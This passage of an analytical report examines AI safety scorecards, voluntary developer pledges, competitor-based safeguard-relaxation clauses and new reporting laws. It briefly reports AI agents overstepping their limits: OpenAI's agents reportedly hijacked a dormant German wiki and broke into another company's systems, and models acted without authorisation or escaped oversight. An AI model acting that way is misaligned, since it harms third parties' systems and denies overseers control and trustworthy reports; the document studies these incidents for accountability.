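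Letter grades can make small differences look large. OpenAI fell from C+ to C after the December 2025 edition, but its score of 2.28 was 0.02 short of another C+. xAI missed a D− by 0.05. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers disagreed by much more than these margins.

The two scorecards rank the eight companies they both cover in a similar order, with a rank correlation of about 0.8, where 1 means identical order. But this agreement is weak evidence about the companies' conduct, because both scorecards rely heavily on the same published documents. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are true. It also finds it hard to tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just discloses little about them.

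One of the institute's six areas, current harms, depends less than the others on what companies say about themselves. It covers lawsuits, reported incidents and results from safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). A company can't improve its benchmark results by publishing a longer policy. Reviewers thought Alibaba did better than expected on the benchmarks, while Mistral and DeepSeek did badly. The institute warns that good results show only a minimum level of safety, since benchmarks miss many harms.

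Several smaller scorecards assess some of the same things. SaferAI, another non-profit, rates companies' safety frameworks, which explain how they will identify and limit severe risks. It looks at how a company identifies risks, when it considers them too high, what it does about them and who is responsible. The two ratings are not fully independent, because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, although its own panel decides the grades.

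AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluated companies' efforts to prevent catastrophic risks. It was last updated in September 2025, so companies get no credit on it for improvements made since then. The Future of Life Institute still uses the site's list of safety research but has had to add later papers itself. A newer project, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, turns the documents that developers publish with their models into trading cards, so readers can compare the safety evidence and look for gaps.

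### Why the average fell from 58 to 41

The transparency index's average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) treats the fall as a general decline in disclosure. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), published in October when the 2025 edition was still the latest, warns that the criteria had changed. The companies assessed and the way the team collected information had also changed.

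| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Companies that filed their own report | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

Wan and colleagues give 2024 and 2025 scores for eight of the nine companies that appear in both editions. The average for these eight fell about 6 points, from about 53 to 47. The average for all scored companies fell 17 points, mostly because the two editions scored different companies. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged less than 22.

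Companies that file their own reports also score much higher. The seven that did so in 2025 averaged 54, not far below the average for 2024, when every company filed. The other six averaged 25. A company that files can disclose facts that outsiders could not find, such as how it organises its staff. But companies that refuse to file may also be more secretive in general.

Wan and colleagues tried to separate these explanations with six indicators for which the evidence has to be public whether or not a company files, such as a log of changes to the model. Companies that filed earned an average of 4.6 points on these indicators, and the others earned 3.5. This gap is proportionally smaller than the gap in overall scores, so both explanations probably play a part.

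Researchers can easily miss even public information. In 2025 the team used an AI agent to search again for information on the six companies that had not filed. The agent found relevant material that the human searchers had overlooked on an average of about 13 indicators per company, although it also missed things they had found. In 2023 the team compiled all the evidence itself, so that year's scores may have been somewhat too low, which would exaggerate the rise in 2024.

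The new criteria make the trend even harder to interpret. Some are stricter; for example, a company could once earn a point for describing its model's capabilities in general terms, but now has to list those it deliberately trained for. Others are easier to meet, because companies need to name only their five largest sources of each type of data, and can sometimes earn a point by explaining that they lack a piece of information and naming who has it. Nobody has re-marked the 2024 reports under the new criteria, so the net effect is unknown.

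Some companies' score drops are more informative than others. Mistral's score fell from 55 points to 18, but the company had stopped filing a report, and the team had switched from scoring a model that anyone could download to scoring a closed one.

Meta's fall of 29 points and OpenAI's fall of 14 are stronger evidence that companies disclosed less, because these two filed reports in both years. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named none in 2025. Meta disclosed the type and number of chips it used to train its earlier model, but for Llama 4 it disclosed only the type and published no technical report.

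IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72, despite the new criteria. IBM answered six indicators that no other company did and was one of two companies to disclose the cost of building its model, about $10 million. It also followed the format of the team's sample answers in almost all of its own. Some of its rise may therefore reflect skill at completing the report, though it did disclose the information.

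### What companies revealed when someone asked

The clearest response to a scorecard came in 2024, when the transparency index first asked companies to file reports. The companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer each earned about half of their points from these new disclosures. Several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their models. Others made easier disclosures, such as confirming that they had not used human labour to create training data.

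Companies published this information in reports they wrote for the index, so the index almost certainly prompted the disclosures. It is less clear whether the ranking did, because companies might have answered the same 100 questions just as fully for researchers who did not plan to rank anyone.

After seeing their draft scores in 2025, companies also clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators. Scores rose by an average of 9.7 points, about a quarter of the final average, and AI21 Labs gained 19 points. These gains overstate how much the public learned, because a company could also gain points by pointing the scoring team to information it had already published.

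Scorecards may also affect how developers protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's permission. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their voluntary commitments to the White House, which most of the companies made in 2023. The average score was 52 per cent, and the highest was OpenAI's 83 per cent. On securing model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies had published nothing about it by the end of 2024.

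Later in 2025, Wan and colleagues found that 8 of their 13 companies disclosed how they protected their model weights, and credited the index with prompting some of these disclosures. This is plausible, but only six companies appear in both studies, and the two teams used different criteria. Disclosure also doesn't show that the protections work.

Some of the gains from 2024 did not last. AI21 Labs had disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its earlier model, but not its next one. The team approached 23 companies in 2025, up from 19, but the number filing reports fell from 14 to 7. One company that declined said it was not an AI developer, and another said its own team was too busy.

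Some of these companies risked little by refusing. Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia declined to take part, and the team did not write reports for them, so they received no score. A company that expects to do badly may prefer to be mentioned briefly among those that declined rather than ranked near the bottom of the table.

Companies that did engage often gave reasons for withholding information. Anthropic used the same statement about protecting competitive advantage and intellectual property for 27 indicators. Google acknowledged withholding information on 30 and sometimes gave more specific reasons. It argued that revealing its training data could help someone poison that data, and that details of computing power could help competitors copy its methods. If these risks are real, a single point on a scorecard is unlikely to outweigh them.

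The first edition may have influenced governments more than companies, which matters because laws can apply to developers that ignore rankings. Wan and colleagues say policymakers drew on that edition for the European Union's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress.

### Who answers the survey

The Future of Life Institute also depends on companies' cooperation. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered its 2026 survey and took the top five places. They averaged 1.83, compared with 0.58 for the four that did not answer. As with the transparency index, more open companies may be more willing to answer. But answering can also raise a company's grade, because it is one of the ten indicators for information sharing and gives reviewers evidence they would not otherwise have.

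xAI had answered the survey for every earlier edition but did not answer in 2026, when it fell from fourth place to seventh. The institute sent out the survey in April, before the panel graded anyone, so the fall cannot explain xAI's silence. The silence may have contributed to the fall, but xAI also got an F for current harms, partly because of reports that people had used its chatbot to make sexual images of minors. Its withdrawal also suggests that fear of a bad grade was not enough to keep it cooperating.

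Greater openness can also expose a company to criticism. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside safety testing fitted in with internal use of its models. It said outsiders had finished testing only after a period of broad use within the company. The institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use earlier. Companies that disclosed nothing may have done the same or worse, but reviewers could not criticise them for it. OpenAI still had the best record for risk assessment, so the disclosure does not seem to have hurt it much.

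Like the survey, another indicator depends on a company's relationship with the institute. It records whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could oppose the ban and still test its models carefully. These are only two of the 37 indicators, but they make the grade partly a measure of agreement with the institute.

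### Mistral's objection

Mistral, a French developer, came last in its first appearance on the AI Safety Index. The company told the news agency AFP that the framework did not suit how it develops models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral makes open models, which users can download and modify, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind develop closed ones. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said it had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without getting a response to the survey.

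Mistral's objection has some merit. One indicator scores companies on whether they prevent customers from removing a model's safeguards by training it further. A company that runs the model on its own computers can restrict such training, but it has little control over a copy that someone else has downloaded. Releasing the model openly may still be dangerous, and the panel is entitled to mark Mistral down for that, but the low mark would then reflect a disagreement about open models as well as any carelessness.

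Releasing open models explains only part of Mistral's low score. Mistral had not published a safety framework, which it could have done for an open model, and it did badly on the safety benchmarks. Alibaba and Z.ai also release open models, and both scored more than twice as high, although each still got only a D−.

The five developers of open models averaged 50 on the transparency index in 2025, compared with 35 for the other eight. One indicator gives developers a point for releasing a model's weights. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta still scored low, so companies that release a model do not always explain how they made it.

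### Why the largest developers score in the middle

Wan and colleagues divide the 13 companies into three groups. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs averaged 78, the middle seven averaged 36, and Mistral, Midjourney and xAI averaged 15. The middle group includes five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The researchers suggest that these large developers want to avoid a particularly low rank but have little reason to aim for the top.

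There is some evidence that large developers have little to gain from a top score. The three highest-scoring companies all sell mainly to other businesses, which take on some of the risk when they build a product on someone else's model. These customers may want to know where the training data came from, and IBM advertises its models as trustworthy. A chatbot's ordinary users probably care less about its training data. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, while the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30. However, Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39.

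The evidence that large developers try to avoid the bottom is weaker. Alibaba and DeepSeek also landed in the middle group, although neither filed a report. xAI, a prominent developer, tied for last place. Among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025. The forum's members may score alike because they face similar lawsuits and competitors, whether or not they care about their rank.

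Their totals also hide large differences. On the ten indicators for risks and safeguards, the five members scored 7, 7, 5, 3 and 1. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same mark on 85 of the 100 indicators, but Meta matched each of the other members on fewer than 70. Close agreement also occurred outside the forum, where Alibaba and DeepSeek matched on 88 indicators, as did Midjourney and xAI.

The bottom group is less clearly separated from the middle than the top group is, with eight points between Alibaba and Mistral but 20 between AI21 Labs and Anthropic. A better test of the researchers' suggestion would be to show companies a provisional ranking and give them a month to disclose more. If companies fear coming last, those near the bottom should add the most. In 2025 the team sent each company only its own scores, so companies had to guess how they compared.

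### Telling an effect from a coincidence

Companies might have changed what they publish even without scorecards. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or expanded safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. It also found that four of the companies it grades had weakened earlier promises to pause development, despite being graded regularly.

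No scorecard of AI developers has a comparison group like the Chinese cities that IPE scored in secret. Randomly dividing 13 AI companies into two groups would not work well, because a single company could dominate the result. IBM's rise of 31 points alone would move the average of a group of six or seven companies by about 5 points.

Randomising the indicators would be more practical. The transparency index team could write 200 indicators and choose 100 at random to send to companies and publish. They would mark the other 100 privately, using only public documents, and mark both sets in the same way a year later. If disclosure rose more on the published indicators, the scorecard would be the likely cause. The extra indicators would take a lot of work to mark, and companies might try to guess the hidden ones, but each company would serve as its own comparison.

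Even this experiment would only show whether a scorecard changes what companies disclose, not how they behave. Safety benchmarks run by outsiders are the nearest equivalent to China's air monitors, but they cover only part of what the scorecards grade. They cannot show, for example, whether a company would delay a profitable model after a worrying test.

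## Pledges, signatory lists and reporting laws for AI developers

Academics and campaigners can grade a developer without its consent, but a list of signatories includes only companies that chose to join. Anyone can see who is on the list and which well-known companies are missing. Checking whether a signatory keeps its promise takes far more work, and outsiders may be unable to do it.

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, onlookers learn little from an act that is very easy for everyone. If careless developers can sign a pledge as easily as careful ones, a signature is poor evidence of care. A pledge is more informative if it includes a later, publicly visible step, such as publishing a document by a certain date, because a company that signs and then misses the date may look worse than one that never signed. A company that fears this can decline to sign, or it can press for wording too vague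 for anyone to show a breach.

### Twenty signatures in Seoul

In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to AGORA's archived copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below them, it promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI signed just before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to 20.

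In December 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared the published frameworks and reported how many companies took each step.

| Step | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed | 20 |
| Published a framework | 12 |
| Set capability thresholds in it | 9 |
| Also gave conditions for halting both development and deployment | 6 |
| Kept to the framework | Unknown |

The counts of 12 and 9 are from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and the 6 comes from combining its separate lists for each element. Under the Seoul text, companies could define thresholds by something other than capability, so the last two counts may slightly understate compliance. But every signatory had promised to stop in the extreme case, and half of the published frameworks did not fully set out when the company would do so.

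Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists IBM and Samsung separately, because IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework covers AI on its own devices. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute graded them in July 2026.

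Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published their frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the pledge can't have prompted all twelve. It probably prompted some of the others. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in February 2025, the month of the deadline. The European Union was drafting its own code at the time, so the three companies may have been preparing for that as well.

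Missing the deadline seems to have had few consequences for the other companies. The official list, on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page, was last updated on 7 February 2025, before the framework deadline, so readers need METR's separate tally to see which companies delivered. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found commitments too vague for outsiders to judge whether companies had kept them.

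### Answers to the OECD's questions

In 2023, the G7 group of rich democracies launched the Hiroshima Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has invited companies to answer 39 questions about how they apply the code, and it publishes the answers. Ten large firms promised to take part in the first round, according to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*. At least seven of them did, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which appear in Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025).

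The reports are hard to compare. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) examined 24 of them in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, ranging from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Only eight wrote mainly as developers, because the scheme also accepts organisations that use other companies' AI. Bogen and colleagues recommend a clearer purpose and stronger checks on the information. They also describe interviews by University of Tokyo researchers in which participants objected to a proposal to rank or score the reports.

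The first round produced 25 reports. The OECD launched a simpler version of the questionnaire in May 2026, and more than 50 organisations pledged to complete it (OECD, 2026). They include Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but also a preparatory school and the Paris public transport operator, so the growing total is a poor guide to what frontier developers are doing. The OECD does not certify or endorse the organisations it lists.

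### Why a company might sign the European code

In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that providers of general-purpose AI models can follow to show that they meet their legal duties under the EU's AI Act. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The list was longer in August 2025, when Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported some 26 names.

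Unlike the Seoul and Hiroshima lists, this one offers signatories a practical benefit as well as recognition. The Commission promises them less paperwork and says it will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the code (European Commission, 2025). A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and prove its compliance some other way. Meta's absence therefore shows that it preferred a different legal route, which is weaker evidence about its safety practices than a refusal to comply would be.

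A signature also commits some companies to more than others. The safety chapter applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models, so a small firm can sign it without taking on any work. The chapter does impose duties on xAI, which signed it while holding some of the lowest marks on public scorecards, so those duties were evidently not heavy enough to deter a company that outsiders consider careless.

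### When one company matches another

Comparison between companies can raise standards when one makes a specific promise that its rivals have not. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown in AI development. Anthropic also committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, without waiting for others to agree. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would match this. The heads of Google DeepMind, xAI and Microsoft also backed the call for a slowdown, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (2026).

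OpenAI went further four days later. It promised regular reports on cases where its models act without authorisation or escape oversight, even if nobody is harmed, and published six such cases. The timing suggests rivalry with Anthropic, but journalists may have done as much to bring about the policy. Reuters had recently revealed that OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had hijacked a dormant German wiki, and that OpenAI officials had known and chosen not to disclose it. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) adds that the company had acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties reported them.

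OpenAI also selected which six reports to publish. It described them as an initial set and warned against using them to judge how often its models misbehave. Readers can examine these reports but don't know what OpenAI left out.

The pledges on embedded evaluators were less than four weeks old in early October 2026, too new to judge by results. Both companies had by then signed a White House accord that calls for external auditors, but such auditors review a company's controls, while embedded evaluators work inside the company. Outsiders will easily see whether each company names its evaluators, but it will be much harder for them to tell whether those evaluators have access to unreleased models and internal test records, or can publish a finding that the company dislikes.

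Not every rival felt obliged to follow. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued for continued rapid development, which suggests that matching works best between companies that already compete to look responsible.

### Clauses that let a company follow its rivals down

Some developers' safety frameworks allow them to relax their safeguards if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker ones, which could lower standards. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, mainly at the London research non-profit GovAI, found some version of this idea in at least six of thirteen published frameworks.

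Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen restrictions only in an extreme emergency and after consulting governments. In October 2024 it widened the exception so that it might also lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and urge the US government to regulate.

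OpenAI added a clause in April 2025 that lets it relax its safeguards in response to a rival's actions, but under stricter conditions. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of certain protections might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It dropped that sentence in September, but still allows for weaker security if other public models with similar capabilities also have weaker security.

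Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are milder cases. They assess how much a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, which may include rivals' models. None of the passages Williams and colleagues quote from these three companies explicitly lets them drop a safeguard because a competitor has.

### GovAI's argument against the clauses

The developers' case for relaxing safeguards rests on three premises:

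1. A rival's model can do the same dangerous things as ours.
2. The rival's safeguards are weaker than ours.
3. Relaxing our safeguards would therefore add little to the total risk.

Anthropic argues that its own model would add little risk in such a case, and OpenAI argues that a careless rival limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. If a terrorist can get help from an unprotected model, another company's refusal to help him may not prevent an attack. Williams and colleagues accept that this is intuitively reasonable. They add that safeguards take time and money and a company may not want to bear that burden alone, a motive the frameworks don't mention.

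They think the first premise is hard to establish. Companies struggle to measure even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections while unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Anthropic would know less about a competitor's model, and might have to rely on published test results that are incomplete, exaggerated or not comparable with its own.

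The second premise is no easier to check. A rival may keep its safeguards secret for security reasons, and its model's behavior may not reveal all of them. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods. A developer that wants to save money has a reason to think poorly of its rival's safeguards, and there may be nobody outside the two companies who can correct it.

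Whether the third premise holds depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues say it holds only if the criminal knows that the rival's model would help him, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using both models together. They think the last condition is unlikely, because models have different strengths.

The premise is weakest for accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous health advice, because the harm grows with the number of people exposed. Suppose a missing safeguard seriously harms one user in a million each year. A careless company without the safeguard has 10 million users, and a careful company with it has 100 million. If the careful company drops the safeguard, the expected number of people harmed each year rises from 10 to 110, although neither model has become more capable.

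Developers could reply that a company with strict safeguards may lose users to the careless one. In this example, if 30 million users switched, the careless company would have 40 million users and harm 40 people, still far fewer than 110. The safeguard would be pointless only if nearly everyone left. This objection is stronger for misuse, because a determined criminal is much more likely to switch than an ordinary user.

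Risks of losing control of an AI system can add up too. If two models each have a separate 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is almost 2 per cent. Williams and colleagues also worry that several escaped systems could make one another more dangerous.

Their last objection applies even if every company measures the risks correctly. If six companies in turn each relax their safeguards enough to raise total risk by 5 per cent, which each considers too little to matter, total risk rises by 34 per cent. Alternatively, one reckless company could lead the rest to cut their safeguards at once. OpenAI's promise to keep its safeguards above its rival's offers some protection. If every company made and kept the same promise, none could use the clause to undercut the rest, but they could all still lower their safeguards to just above those of a company that had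 promised nothing.

Williams and colleagues give no example of a company that has invoked such a clause, so their argument is about what the clauses permit. It is persuasive for accidents and loss of control, but less so for misuse by people who would easily find the weaker model. The clauses also create a problem for anyone who publishes comparisons of developers. Evidence that one company's safeguards are poor might shame that company, but it could also give a company with better safeguards grounds to relax them, much as frugal households used more electricity after learning the local average.

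### Weaker promises to pause

Anthropic changed its policy again in February 2026 with version 3.0, which dropped its earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic has since revised the policy four more times, and METR's *Published company policies* page lists version 3.4 as current.

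A signatory to the Seoul text commits not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds, with no exception for competition. However, the text allows companies' approaches to "evolve" if they explain the changes in public. A company can therefore weaken the most important part of its promise and remain on the list of signatories.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned their pause pledges. Some of them cited competitors as a reason. The institute's reviewers wrote that this had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that its panel includes prominent researchers who share its concerns. Those views may have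 influenced the reviewers' judgement of how much the changes matter, but the changes are in published documents, so readers can compare the old wording with the new.

When Anthropic weakened its pledge, it removed a commitment that employees, customers and journalists could have held it to. A company might defend a weaker promise as a more honest one, and if Anthropic would never have stopped while its rivals carried on, the old pledge gave the public false comfort.

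### What the new laws require

A law can require every large developer to publish a framework, including those that would never have signed a pledge, but it doesn't necessarily make anyone responsible for checking whether the framework is accurate or good enough. The table compares the voluntary schemes with the main laws.

| Measure | What companies promise or must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
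| Seoul commitments | Publish a safety framework | Nobody in particular |
| Hiroshima Process | Answer a questionnaire | Nobody in particular |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it; report serious incidents | No compulsory audit |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours | No compulsory audit |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 |
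| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce risks, keep documents | The Commission, with full powers since August 2026 |
| White House accord | Set up oversight committees and monitoring | External auditors, by voluntary agreement |

California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a company that ignores its own rules now breaks the law as well as a promise. But the company still writes those rules. Precise rules make it easier for the state to prove a breach, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep them vague.

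SB 53 also bans materially false statements about a developer's compliance with its framework, with a civil penalty of up to 1 million dollars per violation. Under the earlier model of false reports, such a penalty may add little. Suppose a set of safety tests costs 10 million dollars, and a false claim to have run them has a one in ten chance of discovery. The developer gains more from running the tests than from lying only if the good reputation they bring is worth at least 99 million dollars, compared with 100 million without any penalty.

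Better detection would help much more. If the chance of discovery were one in two, a reputation worth 19 million would be enough. California's whistleblower protections may therefore matter more than its fines, because employees can know whether the company ran a test. New York's RAISE Act has no such protections, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of these laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Act requires developers to register from November 2026, and its other duties begin on 1 January 2027.

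Legislators in New York and California considered requiring outside checks but dropped the requirement. The first version of New York's bill included it, and it met fierce opposition. California legislators added it in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Developers there now only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, so the public can see when there was no outside check.

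Illinois has gone further by requiring independent audits. How much these audits reveal will depend on the details that mattered in Gujarat, such as who chooses and pays the auditor, and on whether the auditor can see the company's unpublished tests. An audit of whether a company followed its own framework would not establish that the framework was strict enough.

The EU's powers are the strongest of these. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. A company with sales of 20 billion dollars could be fined up to 600 million. With a one in ten chance of discovery, the expected fine would be 60 million dollars, six times the cost of the tests in the example. But most of what a developer reports will still go unchecked unless the Commission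 has enough skilled staff to use these powers. CSIS notes that the Act does not require third-party evaluation.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests some models before their release, under agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. These tests can reveal dangers that a company missed or chose not to mention, but the companies take part voluntarily. The federal government wants a light national law that would override state laws on AI, and a December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge those state laws in court, so the audits in Illinois might never begin.

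At the end of September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House accord. *AI firms to establish independent committees for safety oversight* (Report, 2026) describes its terms. The companies agreed to set up independent committees within or alongside their boards, and to have external auditors and experts assess their existing oversight. They also agreed to monitor their models' capabilities during training and use, with particular attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats. The accord has no legal force, although its measures could later become law. Meta signed it although it had refused to sign the European code, which the Commission can use to judge whether a company is obeying the law.

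## Whether the field results carry over to AI developers

The case for rewarding good safety reporting with public recognition rests on five premises:

1. Some of a developer's peers already comply.
2. An audience that the developer cares about is watching.
3. Outsiders can see the conduct that counts.
4. The comparison is with better performers.
5. The gain from recognition outweighs the cost of complying.

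The field experiments suggest that recognition can fail when even one of these is false.

### Enough peers who comply

In Dhaka, the warning about exposure worked only in markets where a fair share of firms already paid VAT. AI developers meet a similar condition for publishing safety documents, since 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories had a safety framework by December 2025, but far fewer let outsiders check the claims in these documents.

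*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the deepest checks so far, in which independent evaluators get roughly an employee's access to a developer's systems, staff and records. In the first, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents. In July and August, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into another company's systems.

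Outside checking is also rare in published safety research. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28 per cent.

AI also has far fewer firms. *Unmitigated?* (2026) counts 13 developers of general-purpose AI among the world's 100 largest companies and estimates that there are about 31 in the top 1,000, although that estimate depends on just two companies in a sample of 100. A peer group of 13 is slightly larger than the typical cluster in Dhaka, which had ten firms. But Dhaka had 1,522 clusters, and some had better norms than others. The leading AI developers form a single cluster, so if its norm is poor, there is no other cluster with a better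 one.

### Who is watching

A shopkeeper's audience is the neighboring shops, while an AI developer's includes investors, staff, customers, insurers and rivals. Of these groups, the best evidence is about investors.

Companies listed in the United States must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as such a risk rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 72 per cent in 2025. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these warnings match the harm AI later causes. The researchers sorted warnings and incidents into 24 types of risk and studied 1,901 incidents where the company that built or used the AI had filed reports before and after the incident.

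In half of these cases, the company did not mention that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular report. The warnings covered 67 per cent of incidents in which a system failed or came under attack, but only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as damage to public information. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents. Investors who rely on these filings therefore learn mainly about risks that could cost the company money.

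Share prices give little sign that investors reward safety. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles to test whether shares more sensitive to news about a type of AI risk earn different returns. Only misinformation had a reliable effect, and coverage of it peaked mostly when governments were making AI policy. News about the safety of AI systems did not form a usable measure. However, Shen's method detects only risks that affect many companies at once. Investors might still punish a single developer for a bad safety record, and a study of share prices on the days scorecards come out would test this more directly.

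When Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in autumn 2026, it warned investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and business, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. But it also warned that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation, as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports. If the public blames every developer for one developer's accident, each developer gains less from being careful. For example, if 13 developers were equally likely to cause such an accident, one that halved its own risk would reduce the industry's risk by only about 4 per cent.

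Investors also want growth. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the Wharton professor David Hsu points out that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. Investors who dislike its safety record may have little say, because the founders would remain largely in control through a special share, according to the blogger thezvi's reading of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

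Staff may have more influence, because a developer can't easily replace its best researchers. But a search found no surveys from 2025 or 2026 on whether staff choose or leave employers over safety.

The evidence here on business customers and insurers is only indirect. The companies that scored highest for transparency sell mainly to businesses, but they may have other reasons to be open. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that insurers have asked to exclude AI risks from their policies and that governments have yet to decide on these requests. Under a blanket exclusion, insurers would have no reason to distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

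Governments are customers too, and they can make safety a condition of a contract. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and health care. They rate likely compliance as high for a legal mandate, medium for a condition of federal contracts and medium-low for an industry-run certificate. They rate the certificate lowest because they consider fear of going without it a weak incentive. The ratings are the researchers' judgements and concern security against theft and misuse, not safety reporting as a whole.

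Rivals are probably the most attentive audience. Within days of Anthropic's promise to host embedded evaluators, OpenAI made the same promise. As in Dhaka's more compliant markets, a company that takes on a burden has reason to resent a competitor that doesn't.

### What outsiders can see

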